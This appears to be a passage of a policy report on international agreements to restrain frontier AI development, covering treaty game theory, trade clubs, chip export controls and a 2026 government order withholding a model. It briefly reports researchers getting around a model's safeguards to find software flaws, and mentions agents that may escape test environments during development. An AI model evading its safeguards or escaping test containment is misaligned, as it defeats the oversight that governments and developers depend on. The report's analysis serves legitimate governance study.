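The usual argument for racing is that the winner could dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) first model this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4 to a state, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. They then argue that joint racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. They also doubt that the winner could dominate, because rivals might steal its model or sabotage its data centres. They therefore lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of joint racing to 1.

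Racing now gains a state nothing if its rival shows restraint. But if the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint, so with these payoffs racing is never the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do so. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. Restraint would have a clear advantage if racing alone were worth less than joint restraint, because a state that trusted its rival to show restraint would then do worse by racing.

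An agreement can also reduce what a defector stands to gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* models a race between two blocs and compares agreements by how much the first bloc to defect could improve its chance of winning. Suppose that winning is worth 100, and that restarting the race adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 300, for an expected loss of 15. A bloc would stay in the agreement if defecting improved its chance of winning by ten points, a gain of 10, but would leave if the improvement were twenty points.

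### Minimum-participation clauses

An entry-into-force clause that requires a minimum number of ratifications can also make joining less risky. In the ten-state example, suppose the treaty needs all ten. Each state then chooses between 15 if it ratifies and 0 if it refuses, so all ten ratify. Without the clause, no state would believe that its refusal would make the treaty collapse.

According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements (2015)*, almost all international environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause. In its model, players vote for the most efficient membership requirement and then meet it, and the mechanism was highly effective in experiments. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements (2005)* similarly finds in theory that a suitable threshold can bring even a treaty of all countries into force.

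A clause requiring all ten states to ratify is weak because states can rewrite it. If nine had ratified and the tenth refused, the nine could gain 13 each by dropping the requirement and going ahead. A state that expected this would refuse to ratify, because it would get 18 as the only outsider.

For the United States and China this problem is smaller, because neither would want to go ahead without the other. A clause delaying the treaty's limits until both had ratified would mainly reassure them. *Reaching for the Threshold (2025)* describes such rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate, which is the main obstacle if frontier AI is an assurance game. The Senate could approve a treaty knowing that American developers would face no limits until China had ratified too. But the clause protects members only at the start, so the treaty would also have to suspend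 its limits if either country later left.

### Benefits for members only

Restraint benefits everyone, but a treaty can also offer benefits that only members receive. In the ten-state example, a state that joins a working treaty gives up 5 and gets back 2 from its own restraint, for a net loss of 3. A members-only benefit worth more than 3 would therefore bring in all ten states.

*Governing dual-use technologies (2024)*, a set of case studies of security agreements, finds that they use shared benefits to attract members. Most proposals for AI include the same idea. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could develop frontier AI together, or share access to it, partly to encourage participation. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) (2023)* proposes a joint laboratory combined with a moratorium on advanced AI elsewhere. As many countries as possible would join the moratorium, but only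 selected researchers would work on the most advanced systems. Countries without access to the research would still receive economic benefits.

Scholefield and colleagues note that sharing could also appeal to leading states, because it might increase their share of the world market. An American company that supplied models to every treaty member would have more customers.

Joining has to offer countries more than they can get without it. Kazakhstan or Kenya can already download Moonshot's models, and WAICO offers its members help without asking for any restraint. Ho and colleagues raise two further difficulties: useful AI systems can also have harmful uses, which limits how widely members could share them, and many poorer countries lack the infrastructure and trained staff to benefit.

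The United States and China, the most important states to include, would gain the least from shared models. Both have their own, so neither would accept limits in return for access to someone else's. China does want advanced chips, which Belfield treats as a key incentive in all four of his proposed institutions, but that offer works through trade restrictions.

### Side payments

States that gain from a treaty can also compensate others for joining. In the unequal two-state example, China gained 2 while the United States lost 1. If China gave the United States something worth between 1 and 2, both would gain. The compensation could be money, a concession on critical minerals, or stricter inspections in China than in the United States, though Beijing would probably see unequal inspections as a humiliation.

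Payments helped bring India into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. India had planned to make and use more of these chemicals. It joined in 1992 after members promised to help pay for phasing them out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The treaty's trade restrictions were also shrinking India's potential market, so the case is weak evidence that payments alone would persuade a state to join.

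Payments can also weaken the treaty by giving the states that pay a reason to leave. In the ten-state example, a fourth state would want slightly more than 3 to join the original three. Its restraint is worth 2 to each of them, or 6 in total, so they could pay it and still have about 2 each instead of 1. But any of the original three could then get 6 by leaving and ending its payments, if the others carried on. The payments work only if the states that make them have some other reason to stay.

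A deposit could give a state a reason to stay in an agreement. Under the scheme in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, members pay into a common fund and receive refunds that depend on how far they cut their emissions. A state that leaves gives up its refunds. In the ten-state example, a deposit of more than 3 would make leaving unprofitable, but it would not persuade a state to join. For the United States and China, the deposit would also have to be enormous to outweigh the profits they hope to make from leading in AI.

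### Deep rules or wide membership

States readily join treaties that require little of them. Finus notes that almost every country signed the 1992 framework convention on climate change, which set no specific limits on emissions, while only 38 states accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol five years later.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses an example with eleven states to show how this trade-off arises. Each state prefers a different limit on pollution, and the members vote on a single limit. If all eleven join, they adopt the limit that the sixth-strictest state prefers. If only the five strictest join, they adopt the limit that the third-strictest prefers. Including states that prefer looser limits therefore weakens the rule for the other members.

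The trade-off disappears in Gilligan's model, where members can accept different limits. A reluctant state can then make a small cut without excusing anyone else from a large one. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols both set different limits for different members, and a frontier AI treaty could do the same for some of its members. Kazakhstan has no frontier developer, so it could promise only to license and inspect large data centres, while the United States and China accepted limits on training. But those two would be unlikely to accept very different limits, because the country with the looser limit would gain an advantage. They would probably settle on whatever limit the more reluctant of the two could accept.

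*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Specific obligations reduced the number of states that ratified, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Help for members, such as money or technology, increased ratification substantially, and dispute settlement procedures also increased it.

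This is encouraging for a treaty that needs inspections. But Bernauer and colleagues could study only treaties that governments had negotiated, and they acknowledge that some of the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty. Governments may also tolerate environmental monitors more easily than foreign inspectors in laboratories that do military work.

### Does high compliance show that treaties work?

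Many international lawyers believe that states nearly always keep their treaties. If so, a frontier AI agreement might need little enforcement once states had joined. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) defends a careful version of this view. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to combine these cases into one measure. They still think it reasonable to assume that states tend to comply. States choose which treaties to sign and help to write them, and officials follow established rules by habit because reconsidering every decision would take too much time.

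Chayes and Chayes argue that breaches often have innocent causes, which can include an ambiguous treaty or a government that lacks the staff to carry it out. In those cases, they think the best response is to clarify the rule or provide help. They also ask for only enough compliance to protect the interests behind the treaty.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance may be high because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They compare treaties to school orchestras, which may stop rehearsing without making more mistakes if they switch to easier music. Counting mistakes would therefore not show that rehearsals are useless.

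In one example, two countries could cut tariffs of 100%. The deeper the cut, the more each country could gain by cheating, and the longer the punishment needed to deter it. A cut of 5% needs the threat of two periods of punishment. Even if the punishment lasted forever, no cut deeper than about 37% would hold.

Arms control gives them some support. Downs and colleagues point out that the SALT II agreement of 1979 let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, roughly what both had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty, the precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for their superintelligence ban, required much more and was violated many times. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic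 politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

Downs and colleagues have a harder time explaining the later treaties that eliminated medium-range missiles and cut strategic warheads by about 40%, because these required deep cuts without formal enforcement provisions. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the treaties may have changed less than they appear to. That is possible, but this explanation also makes their theory difficult to disprove.

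Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. The members of the international whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, but whale populations crashed because the quotas were too high.

Which side is more useful depends on what an AI agreement requires. A duty to report incidents is a small burden, and help with reporting may be enough to make it work. A ceiling on training would require the United States and China to give up something that both consider vital, so the warning from Downs and colleagues applies strongly. Good compliance with the Seoul commitments or the Council of Europe convention would be weak evidence that states would keep to such a ceiling.

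### The regulator's dilemma

Large penalties are the obvious way to enforce a demanding rule, but they can discourage states from joining as well as from cheating. Any enforcement system produces some false accusations, and a state deciding whether to join has to consider that risk.

In a simple model, membership is worth 10 to a state, staying out is worth 0, and following the rules reduces the value of membership by 4. A state that cheats avoids this reduction and gains another 5, net of what it takes to hide the cheating. Members punish a cheating state with probability 50% and wrongly punish an honest one with probability 5%. The penalty is *F*.

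- An honest member expects 10 − 4 − 0.05*F*.
- A cheating member expects 10 + 5 − 0.5*F*.

A state does better by joining and complying than by joining and cheating if the penalty for cheating, *F*, is more than 20, and better than by staying out if *F* is less than 120. Any penalty between 20 and 120 therefore makes states want both to join and to comply. At a penalty of 60, a member that complies expects to gain 3, while one that cheats expects to lose 15.

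Weak detection can eliminate this range. If members caught only 10% of cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 180 to deter them, but honest states would refuse to join if it were more than 120, so no penalty would work. If detection stayed at 10% but the chance of wrongful punishment fell to 1%, any penalty between 100 and 600 would work.

States face a serious risk of being falsely accused of breaking frontier AI rules. A large data centre suspected of secretly training a new model might only be running existing ones, and testers could disagree about whether a model posed an unacceptable risk. The innocent breaches that Chayes and Chayes describe would add to the number of honest states facing punishment. A procedure for settling disputes before members impose a penalty would reduce this risk, which may partly explain why such procedures attract members, as Bernauer and colleagues found.

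States do not normally pay fines to each other, so the penalty would more likely be a loss of chips, market access or treaty benefits. The model also assumes that members would impose it. Members that depended on trade with China might hesitate to punish it, much as American politicians hesitated over Japan's ships.

### Allies first or rivals first

Belfield and Amodei would begin with democracies and bring in China later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* also argues for starting with democracies. According to the paper, limits on chip exports will only buy time while algorithms improve, so democracies should make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards. Companies would then profit from being safe.

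Starting with allies is practical because they trust one another more and share more intelligence, and because a small group with similar aims may agree on stricter rules. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large founding groups make shallower trade agreements because their members want different things. They expect follow-up agreements to avoid this problem, which suggests that a group could set strict rules first and expand later. The postwar trade system is a counterexample. Gilligan notes that it began in 1947 with 23 members and that its founders welcomed highly protectionist countries such as India instead of waiting for them to change.

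In the coalition model, suppose again that the United States loses 5 and gains 3 from its own restraint, and that China stays out. American allies have few frontier developers to restrain, so their membership benefits the United States very little, and it still loses almost 2 overall. An allied agreement on burdensome limits would therefore leave its most important member worse off unless trade pressure changed the payoffs.

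The Toda Peace Institute raises two other objections. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, and many of those are outside the alliance. States are also less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. The institute points out that the nuclear inspection system was designed for rivals as well as friends. It concedes that negotiations on biological weapons inspections collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected a draft that had taken a decade. But it concludes that governments should start early on AI because inspection is difficult.

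Starting with rivals would cover most of the danger at once. Scher and colleagues would begin this way, and Scholefield and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China would give other states a powerful incentive to sign. Climate research gives some support for starting with the largest contributors. In a model described in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, talks among the twenty or so biggest emitters reduce emissions even if they end in two or three competing treaties rather than one. The comparison is imperfect because any group's emissions cuts help, whereas a single dangerous AI system could undo everyone else's restraint.

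The disadvantage is that either the United States or China can block everything. The two rivals have so far struggled to open even a channel for reporting incidents, and allies that waited for them could lose years they might have spent developing common tests.

States could adopt the rules in stages, according to how much they give up by following each one. Allies could begin now with duties that are worth having whatever China does, such as shared testing methods and incident reports. Limits on training could wait until both the United States and China had ratified them, so that neither would have to act alone. Washington and its allies would need to negotiate those limits with Beijing from the beginning, because China is unlikely to sign a text it had no part in writing.

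## Can access to chips and markets draw outsiders in?

Members of a treaty can give other states a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stay out. In the ten-state example from the previous section, joining a working treaty leaves a state 3 worse off, so it will join if it would lose more than 3 from the restrictions.

The restrictions hurt outsiders more when more members impose them. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that closes its market. Three members can impose a loss of only 1.5, which is too little to make a fourth state join. Once there are seven members, the loss reaches 3.5 and the last three states do better by joining. If newcomers also had to stop trading with the remaining outsiders, joining would become the better choice only at eight members.

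### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, within about ten years. It could take effect only after at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so its trade restrictions would close a large market to outsiders from the start.

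Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. In 1993 they also stopped exporting them to non-members and stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty also provided for a possible ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Members decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

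A non-member could avoid the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions if the members agreed that it was following the rules and reporting its data. Taiwan, which could not join for diplomatic reasons, followed the rules anyway to protect its trade. South Korea first expanded its own CFC production, then joined in 1992. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) attributes the change to the prospect of losing Western markets. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol.

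The trade measures were not the only reason countries joined. Members set up a fund for poorer countries in 1990, a promise of money helped bring in India, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. But the threat of trade restrictions was believable because carrying it out helped the members. Without the restrictions, CFC production could have moved to non-members, which would have hurt both the ozone layer and the members' chemical companies.

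### Nordhaus's climate club

The Yale economist William Nordhaus tested a similar idea for greenhouse gases in *Climate Clubs* (2015). His model divides the world into fifteen regions. Club members adopt a common minimum price on carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon went into making them. Each region compares the cost of cutting its emissions with the cost of the tariff.

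With no tariff, the only stable outcome was for regions to cut emissions very little. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% or 3% was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, it took a tariff of around 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff left many regions outside. Raising the carbon price makes membership more expensive but doesn't increase the harm a given tariff does to outsiders.

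The tariff also benefits the members, because it raises revenue and pushes down the price of their imports. They would therefore have a reason to impose it even after an outsider had refused to join. The threats in Barrett's model were weak because members lacked such a reason to carry them out.

Restraint on frontier AI probably resembles the $100 case. American companies exported about $2 trillion of goods in 2024, so a 5% tariff in every foreign market would cost them at most about $100 billion a year. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in its last private funding round (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a valuation counts many years of expected profit. Still, a government that expects AI to decide its economic and military future would accept a much larger tariff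 to avoid restraint than a government would accept to avoid a modest carbon price.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but China has shown that it can. In October 2025 it announced wider controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It suspended the controls three weeks later in a truce under which the United States suspended some of its own export rules.

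### Jurisdictional certification

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. The scheme would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI, which the organisation maintains.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, then licenses and supervises the developers under its jurisdiction.
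3. The organisation checks the state's laws and how well it enforces them, and certifies the state if they meet the standards.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods from uncertified states if those goods have AI anywhere in their supply chains.
5. Certified states can also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones.

The organisation could make both trade bans a condition of certification. Brazil would then lose its certificate if it kept buying AI services from an uncertified China, as would Taiwan if it kept selling chips to China. Each new member would make staying out more expensive for the remaining outsiders, as in the ten-state example.

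The design borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well states supervise their airlines. National authorities decide how to respond to a bad result. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's supervision fell short of the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the regulator restored Mexico's rating in September 2023.

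This was easier in aviation than it would be for AI. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, while a user can download a model from almost anywhere. Aviation standards draw on decades of accident investigations, but experts still disagree about how to test a frontier model. The United States also gave up little by restricting Mexican airlines, because American airlines could carry the extra passengers.

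The ban on goods with AI in their supply chains would be the hardest part to enforce. If an engineer in an uncertified state used an AI model to design a car part, nothing in the part would show it. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up on a similar ban for circuit boards. A narrower ban on AI services and on products that contain a model would be more practical, but outsiders would lose less from it.

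*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes certifying models instead. Independent auditors would test every model, American or Chinese, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cloud companies and sites like Hugging Face would have to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. Nobody would have to judge how well Beijing supervises its companies. But certification would apply only to models that a developer wants to distribute, and users could still download an uncertified model from a site abroad.

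### Chips and chipmaking equipment

Chips are the most promising thing to withhold because, as Belfield pointed out, so few countries supply them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Dada adds, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, that South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory and Japan a large share of chipmaking equipment. These four governments and the United States could deny a country almost everything it needs to build a leading data centre, without waiting for seven or eight states out of ten to join.

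Most of these governments already restrict sales to China. The United States began broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added controls on equipment in 2023. But none of them has offered to lift the controls if China meets a safety standard. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, by contrast, gave countries a reason to join because they ended for any country that did.

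The controls have also given China a reason to replace foreign suppliers. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes with older machines, at higher cost and with more defects. Meituan has trained a competitive model entirely on Chinese chips. In the summer of 2025, after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. The H20 was a weakened product, so China gave up less computing power than it would have by refusing Nvidia's best chips. Still, the decision suggests that Beijing will give up some computing power now to become independent later.

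American policy has wavered too. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25%. Chip companies lose money when they cannot sell to China, so they lobby against the controls. If Washington will relax the controls for a share of sales, Beijing has less reason to accept limits on training in exchange for the same chips.

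If the United States were the outsider, the other suppliers would have little power over it. Nvidia is American, ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection. Dada proposes that Europe and other middle powers bargain together, because any single supplier's advantage is fragile. She wants them to use their combined leverage to secure access to American models, which is a much smaller request than asking Washington to restrain its developers.

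### Access to large markets

The European Union has about 450 million consumers, and a developer must accept the AI Act's duties to sell to them. This requirement works well when complying costs less than the market is worth. A company that has already documented and tested a model for Europe may also find it cheaper to do the same everywhere. But companies can choose to keep a model out of the EU instead. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU because it could not predict how regulators would act.

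Excluding all the American developers would be a much bigger step. The EU depends on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. In the same article, Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research says that most European businesses put productivity and performance ahead of full control over their technology. These businesses would oppose a ban. Washington might also respond, as Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs and limit chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminate against American companies. Europe can therefore credibly ask for tests and reports, but it would find it much harder to back up a demand that American developers stop a training run.

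Chinese developers depend less on foreign sales, partly because many publish their models' weights, but they do have American customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) names the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the companies switching to Chinese models to save money, and MacCarthy lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Cursor as users. A ban on Chinese models would raise these companies' costs. In July 2026, 179 American startups asked the White House to preserve access to Chinese open models, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*.

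China has never approved any American models for use in the country, so it cannot threaten to close its market to them, but it could offer to let them in. The offer might interest American developers more than their government, which has accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

### Access to the best models

US AI export controls had concentrated on chips and tools until 12 June 2026, when the government tried withholding a model, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. A private letter from the Commerce Department required the company to get permission before any foreign national used either model, inside or outside the United States. The order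 also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

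The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised to work with the government on standards for future models. The order changed a developer's behaviour, but the developer was an American company already subject to American law. Washington asked nothing of any foreign government, so the episode is only a partial test of whether withholding models could bring states into an agreement. It is better evidence of how customers and governments react when a supplier cuts them off.

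#### Did customers move to Chinese models?

AI Central argues that the order had a lasting effect on the market, citing a rise in Chinese models' share of American companies' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. The share rose from roughly 11% to more than 30%, with a peak of 46%, according to OpenRouter data reported by CNBC. But it had already been above 30% every week since 8 February, four months before the order (Quartz, 2026).

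Other OpenRouter data also show Chinese models taking the lead early. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), a French analysis of the platform's public records, finds that they took a lasting lead in total use around 19 March and accounted for nearly two-thirds of use in July. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the week ending 22 November was their thirtieth in a row ahead of all other models, so that run began in late April or early May.

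AI Central's main example has the same problem. It says Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the ban. But *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* (Škvorc, 2026), Lindy's own account of the move, was last updated on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Škvorc attributes the move to cost.

Price explains most of the longer trend. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. Chinese developers also released several strong models that year, including DeepSeek's V4 in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June.

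The order could still have added to the rise. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, Chinese models' share of American companies' use on OpenRouter briefly reached 63% in the first week of July and was about 58% later that month. Both figures are well above CNBC's peak of 46%, but the two series may use different definitions. Even if the July jump was real, it came just after the release of GLM-5.2, whose daily use on another platform, Vercel, grew about 27-fold in its first full week. Few companies could have built products around Fable 5 in the three days before it disappeared, and those that did could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Quartz says the dispute left many businesses looking for alternatives, which is plausible, but the usage figures cannot separate the dispute's effect from that of lower prices and new releases.

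OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market, because many large companies buy directly from developers or cloud providers. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending records from the payments company Ramp. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

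#### How governments reacted

The order had a clearer effect on political debate. A European Commission spokesman said it further illustrated why Europe needs more technological independence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said Europe must develop capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats.

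The order treated Britain and Japan the same as China. A treaty would need to exempt its members from its restrictions, or joining would not protect them. MacCarthy argues that after this display of a "kill switch", it will be hard to convince other countries to give up Chinese models, because they could lose access to American ones overnight. If he is right, the order weakened Washington's own campaign to keep partners away from Chinese technology.

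Withholding models also has a limited effect because an outsider loses only the difference between the best model and the best one it can still get. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that in May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put Chinese models about eight months behind. Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that had prompted the order, though Anthropic had an interest in showing that its own model was not unusually dangerous. China would lose the least, since American companies officially do not serve users there.

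### Joining or becoming self-reliant

Whether exclusion brings a state into a treaty depends largely on how long the state would take to replace what the members withhold. Suppose a state loses 3 units a year by joining, or 30 over ten years. If it stays out, it loses 8 a year until it has a substitute, plus 10 to develop one. Its total loss from staying out is then 26 if development takes two years and 50 if it takes five, so it does better by joining only in the second case. Joining becomes the better choice when development takes more than two and a half years.

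Distrust lengthens the exclusion needed to make joining worthwhile. If the state thinks its suppliers might cut it off even after it joins, it will pay the 10 for a substitute either way. Joining then costs 40, and exclusion must last three years and nine months before joining is cheaper. Sudden or unexplained restrictions can therefore weaken later threats, even if they do little immediate damage. China's rare earth controls had the same effect. Two months after Beijing's October 2025 controls, the United States launched Pax Silica, which aims to reduce this kind of dependence.

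With an eight-month lag, withholding models falls well short of the turning point in this example. Withholding chips is a stronger threat because replacing ASML's machines would take much longer. But China has been working on replacements for years, and each improvement weakens that threat. No developer can quickly replace the European market, but Europe would also lose access to the products it excluded.

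A threat to withhold chips would be most credible if the supplying countries announced it in advance, tied it to a published safety standard and promised to resume sales to any state that met it. They would also have to compensate their own companies for lost sales, or at least resist pressure to relax the rules. Washington would have to specify which limits on training would restore China's access to Nvidia's best chips. Many American supporters of export controls would refuse, because they want to keep China behind however safely it develops AI. As long as the controls have that purpose, they give China no reason to join a safety agreement and strongly encourage it to build its own chips.

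## What changes when a model's safety cannot be traded?

Trade pressure works best when what members want is a property of the product they buy. For example, a customs laboratory can test whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. Much of a frontier model's safety depends instead on how the developer trained the model, how well it guards the parameters, and what its staff do with the model before release.

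A safety property can be non-tradable in two senses. First, it may belong to a process, so it doesn't cross the border with the product and an importing state cannot inspect it there. Second, it may be impossible to offset, so a careless developer cannot make up for the danger by paying another developer to be more careful. A property can be non-tradable in one sense but not the other. For example, the carbon dioxide emitted in making a ton of steel cannot be detected in the steel, but an equal cut in emissions anywhere else offsets it fully.

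### Products and production methods

Trade law has dealt with hidden production methods for decades. World Trade Organization (WTO) members generally may not discriminate between similar products from different countries. Regulating for Globalization's *Fighting Climate Change* (2021) explains that this causes trouble for climate rules because two products can be physically identical even though making one caused far more emissions or deforestation.

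*Like Products, Health & Environmental Exceptions* (Read, 2004) reviews the two best-known disputes, which concern tuna and shrimp. The United States banned Mexican tuna because the fleet's nets killed too many dolphins. In 1991 a panel under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, found the ban illegal. The United States later banned shrimp from countries that did not make their boats protect sea turtles. In 1998 WTO judges accepted that such a law could qualify as conservation, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly between exporting countries. The United States changed its practice and won in 2001. *Process-Based Trade Related Environmental Measures under the GATT/WTO Rules* (Ayalew) notes that the shrimp ruling is said to contradict the conventional view that trade rules do not support measures based on production methods.

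It is still unsettled how far the WTO's agreement on technical rules covers production methods, according to *What is a Technical Regulation in the TBT Agreement*. IISD's *PPMs Are Back* describes complaints by Indonesia and Malaysia against EU rules on biofuels made from palm oil. In the Malaysian case, a panel accepted the EU's climate aim in 2024 but faulted how the EU had applied the rules.

These cases suggest that members of a treaty could make market access depend on how a developer trains its models, as long as they applied the same conditions to everyone. Governments could also invoke the WTO's national security exception. Evidence will probably be a harder problem than law. Under the American shrimp law, which certified countries much as jurisdictional certification would, an inspector could check whether a boat had the right equipment. Examining a finished model cannot show whether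 a thief copied its parameters or whether its agents escaped a test environment during development.

Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer questions about biology, for example, without being able to help a novice build a weapon. An importing state that tested models could therefore clear weak ones with some confidence, but it would learn much less about the strong ones that a frontier treaty covers.

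The alternative is to ask for records of the process. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* proposes making market access conditional on "governance passports", which are auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that such records might need to support, including claims about the properties of a training run and the safety tests, precautions and computing power a developer used. A passport would let a record of the process accompany the model when it is sold. But somebody would have to check that record against what happened in the data centre, and a developer would need a passport only for a model it wanted to sell.

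### Models that nobody sells

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, 30% of it in the markets of treaty members, and following the treaty's safety rules would cost it $2 billion. If members ban its model until it complies, the developer stands to lose $3 billion, so complying would save it $1 billion. At the same total revenue and compliance cost, the ban would work for any developer that earns more than 20% of its revenue in member markets.

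Below that share, the developer does better by leaving. Developers do sometimes skip a market or delay entering it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026, and found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. Including the UK, there were 68 such cases, and GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models were new and not yet enforceable. A delay protects Europeans' data because the developer isn't processing it, but it does much less against a model that could help someone release a pathogen, since that person can use the model in another country.

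If the developer uses a second model only for its own research, a ban on that model costs it nothing because there are no sales to lose. Compliance still costs $2 billion, so the developer will not comply.

AI companies already have models they have not released. According to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level in the leading mathematics competition and that it would not release for months. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the models known only to companies' own staff were about two months ahead of the public ones. That is a small lead if people do all the research, but a larger one if the hidden model is speeding up work on its successor.

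A ban on sales could make this worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying a model's release unless the developer also slows its research and internal use. Otherwise the developer's staff can use the model to build a more capable one while outsiders have access to neither.

Members could instead ban everything the developer sells until it follows the rules for its internal models too. It would then have $3 billion at stake again, and would comply if it expected members to discover a breach. If it put the chance of detection at only 50%, its expected loss would be $1.5 billion and it would take the risk. The threat works only if the chance of detection is above two in three.

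Even if violations were certain to be detected, a developer might still break the rules, because following them takes time. If early use of the model were worth another $2 billion to the developer's research, compliance would cost $4 billion, and a ban costing $3 billion would not deter it. A host state can threaten the whole $10 billion, because it can close the developer's offices and data centres. Other members can put pressure on the host state, for example by restricting its access to chips, but that works poorly against the United States. A state-run project has no sales, so only pressure on the government could affect it.

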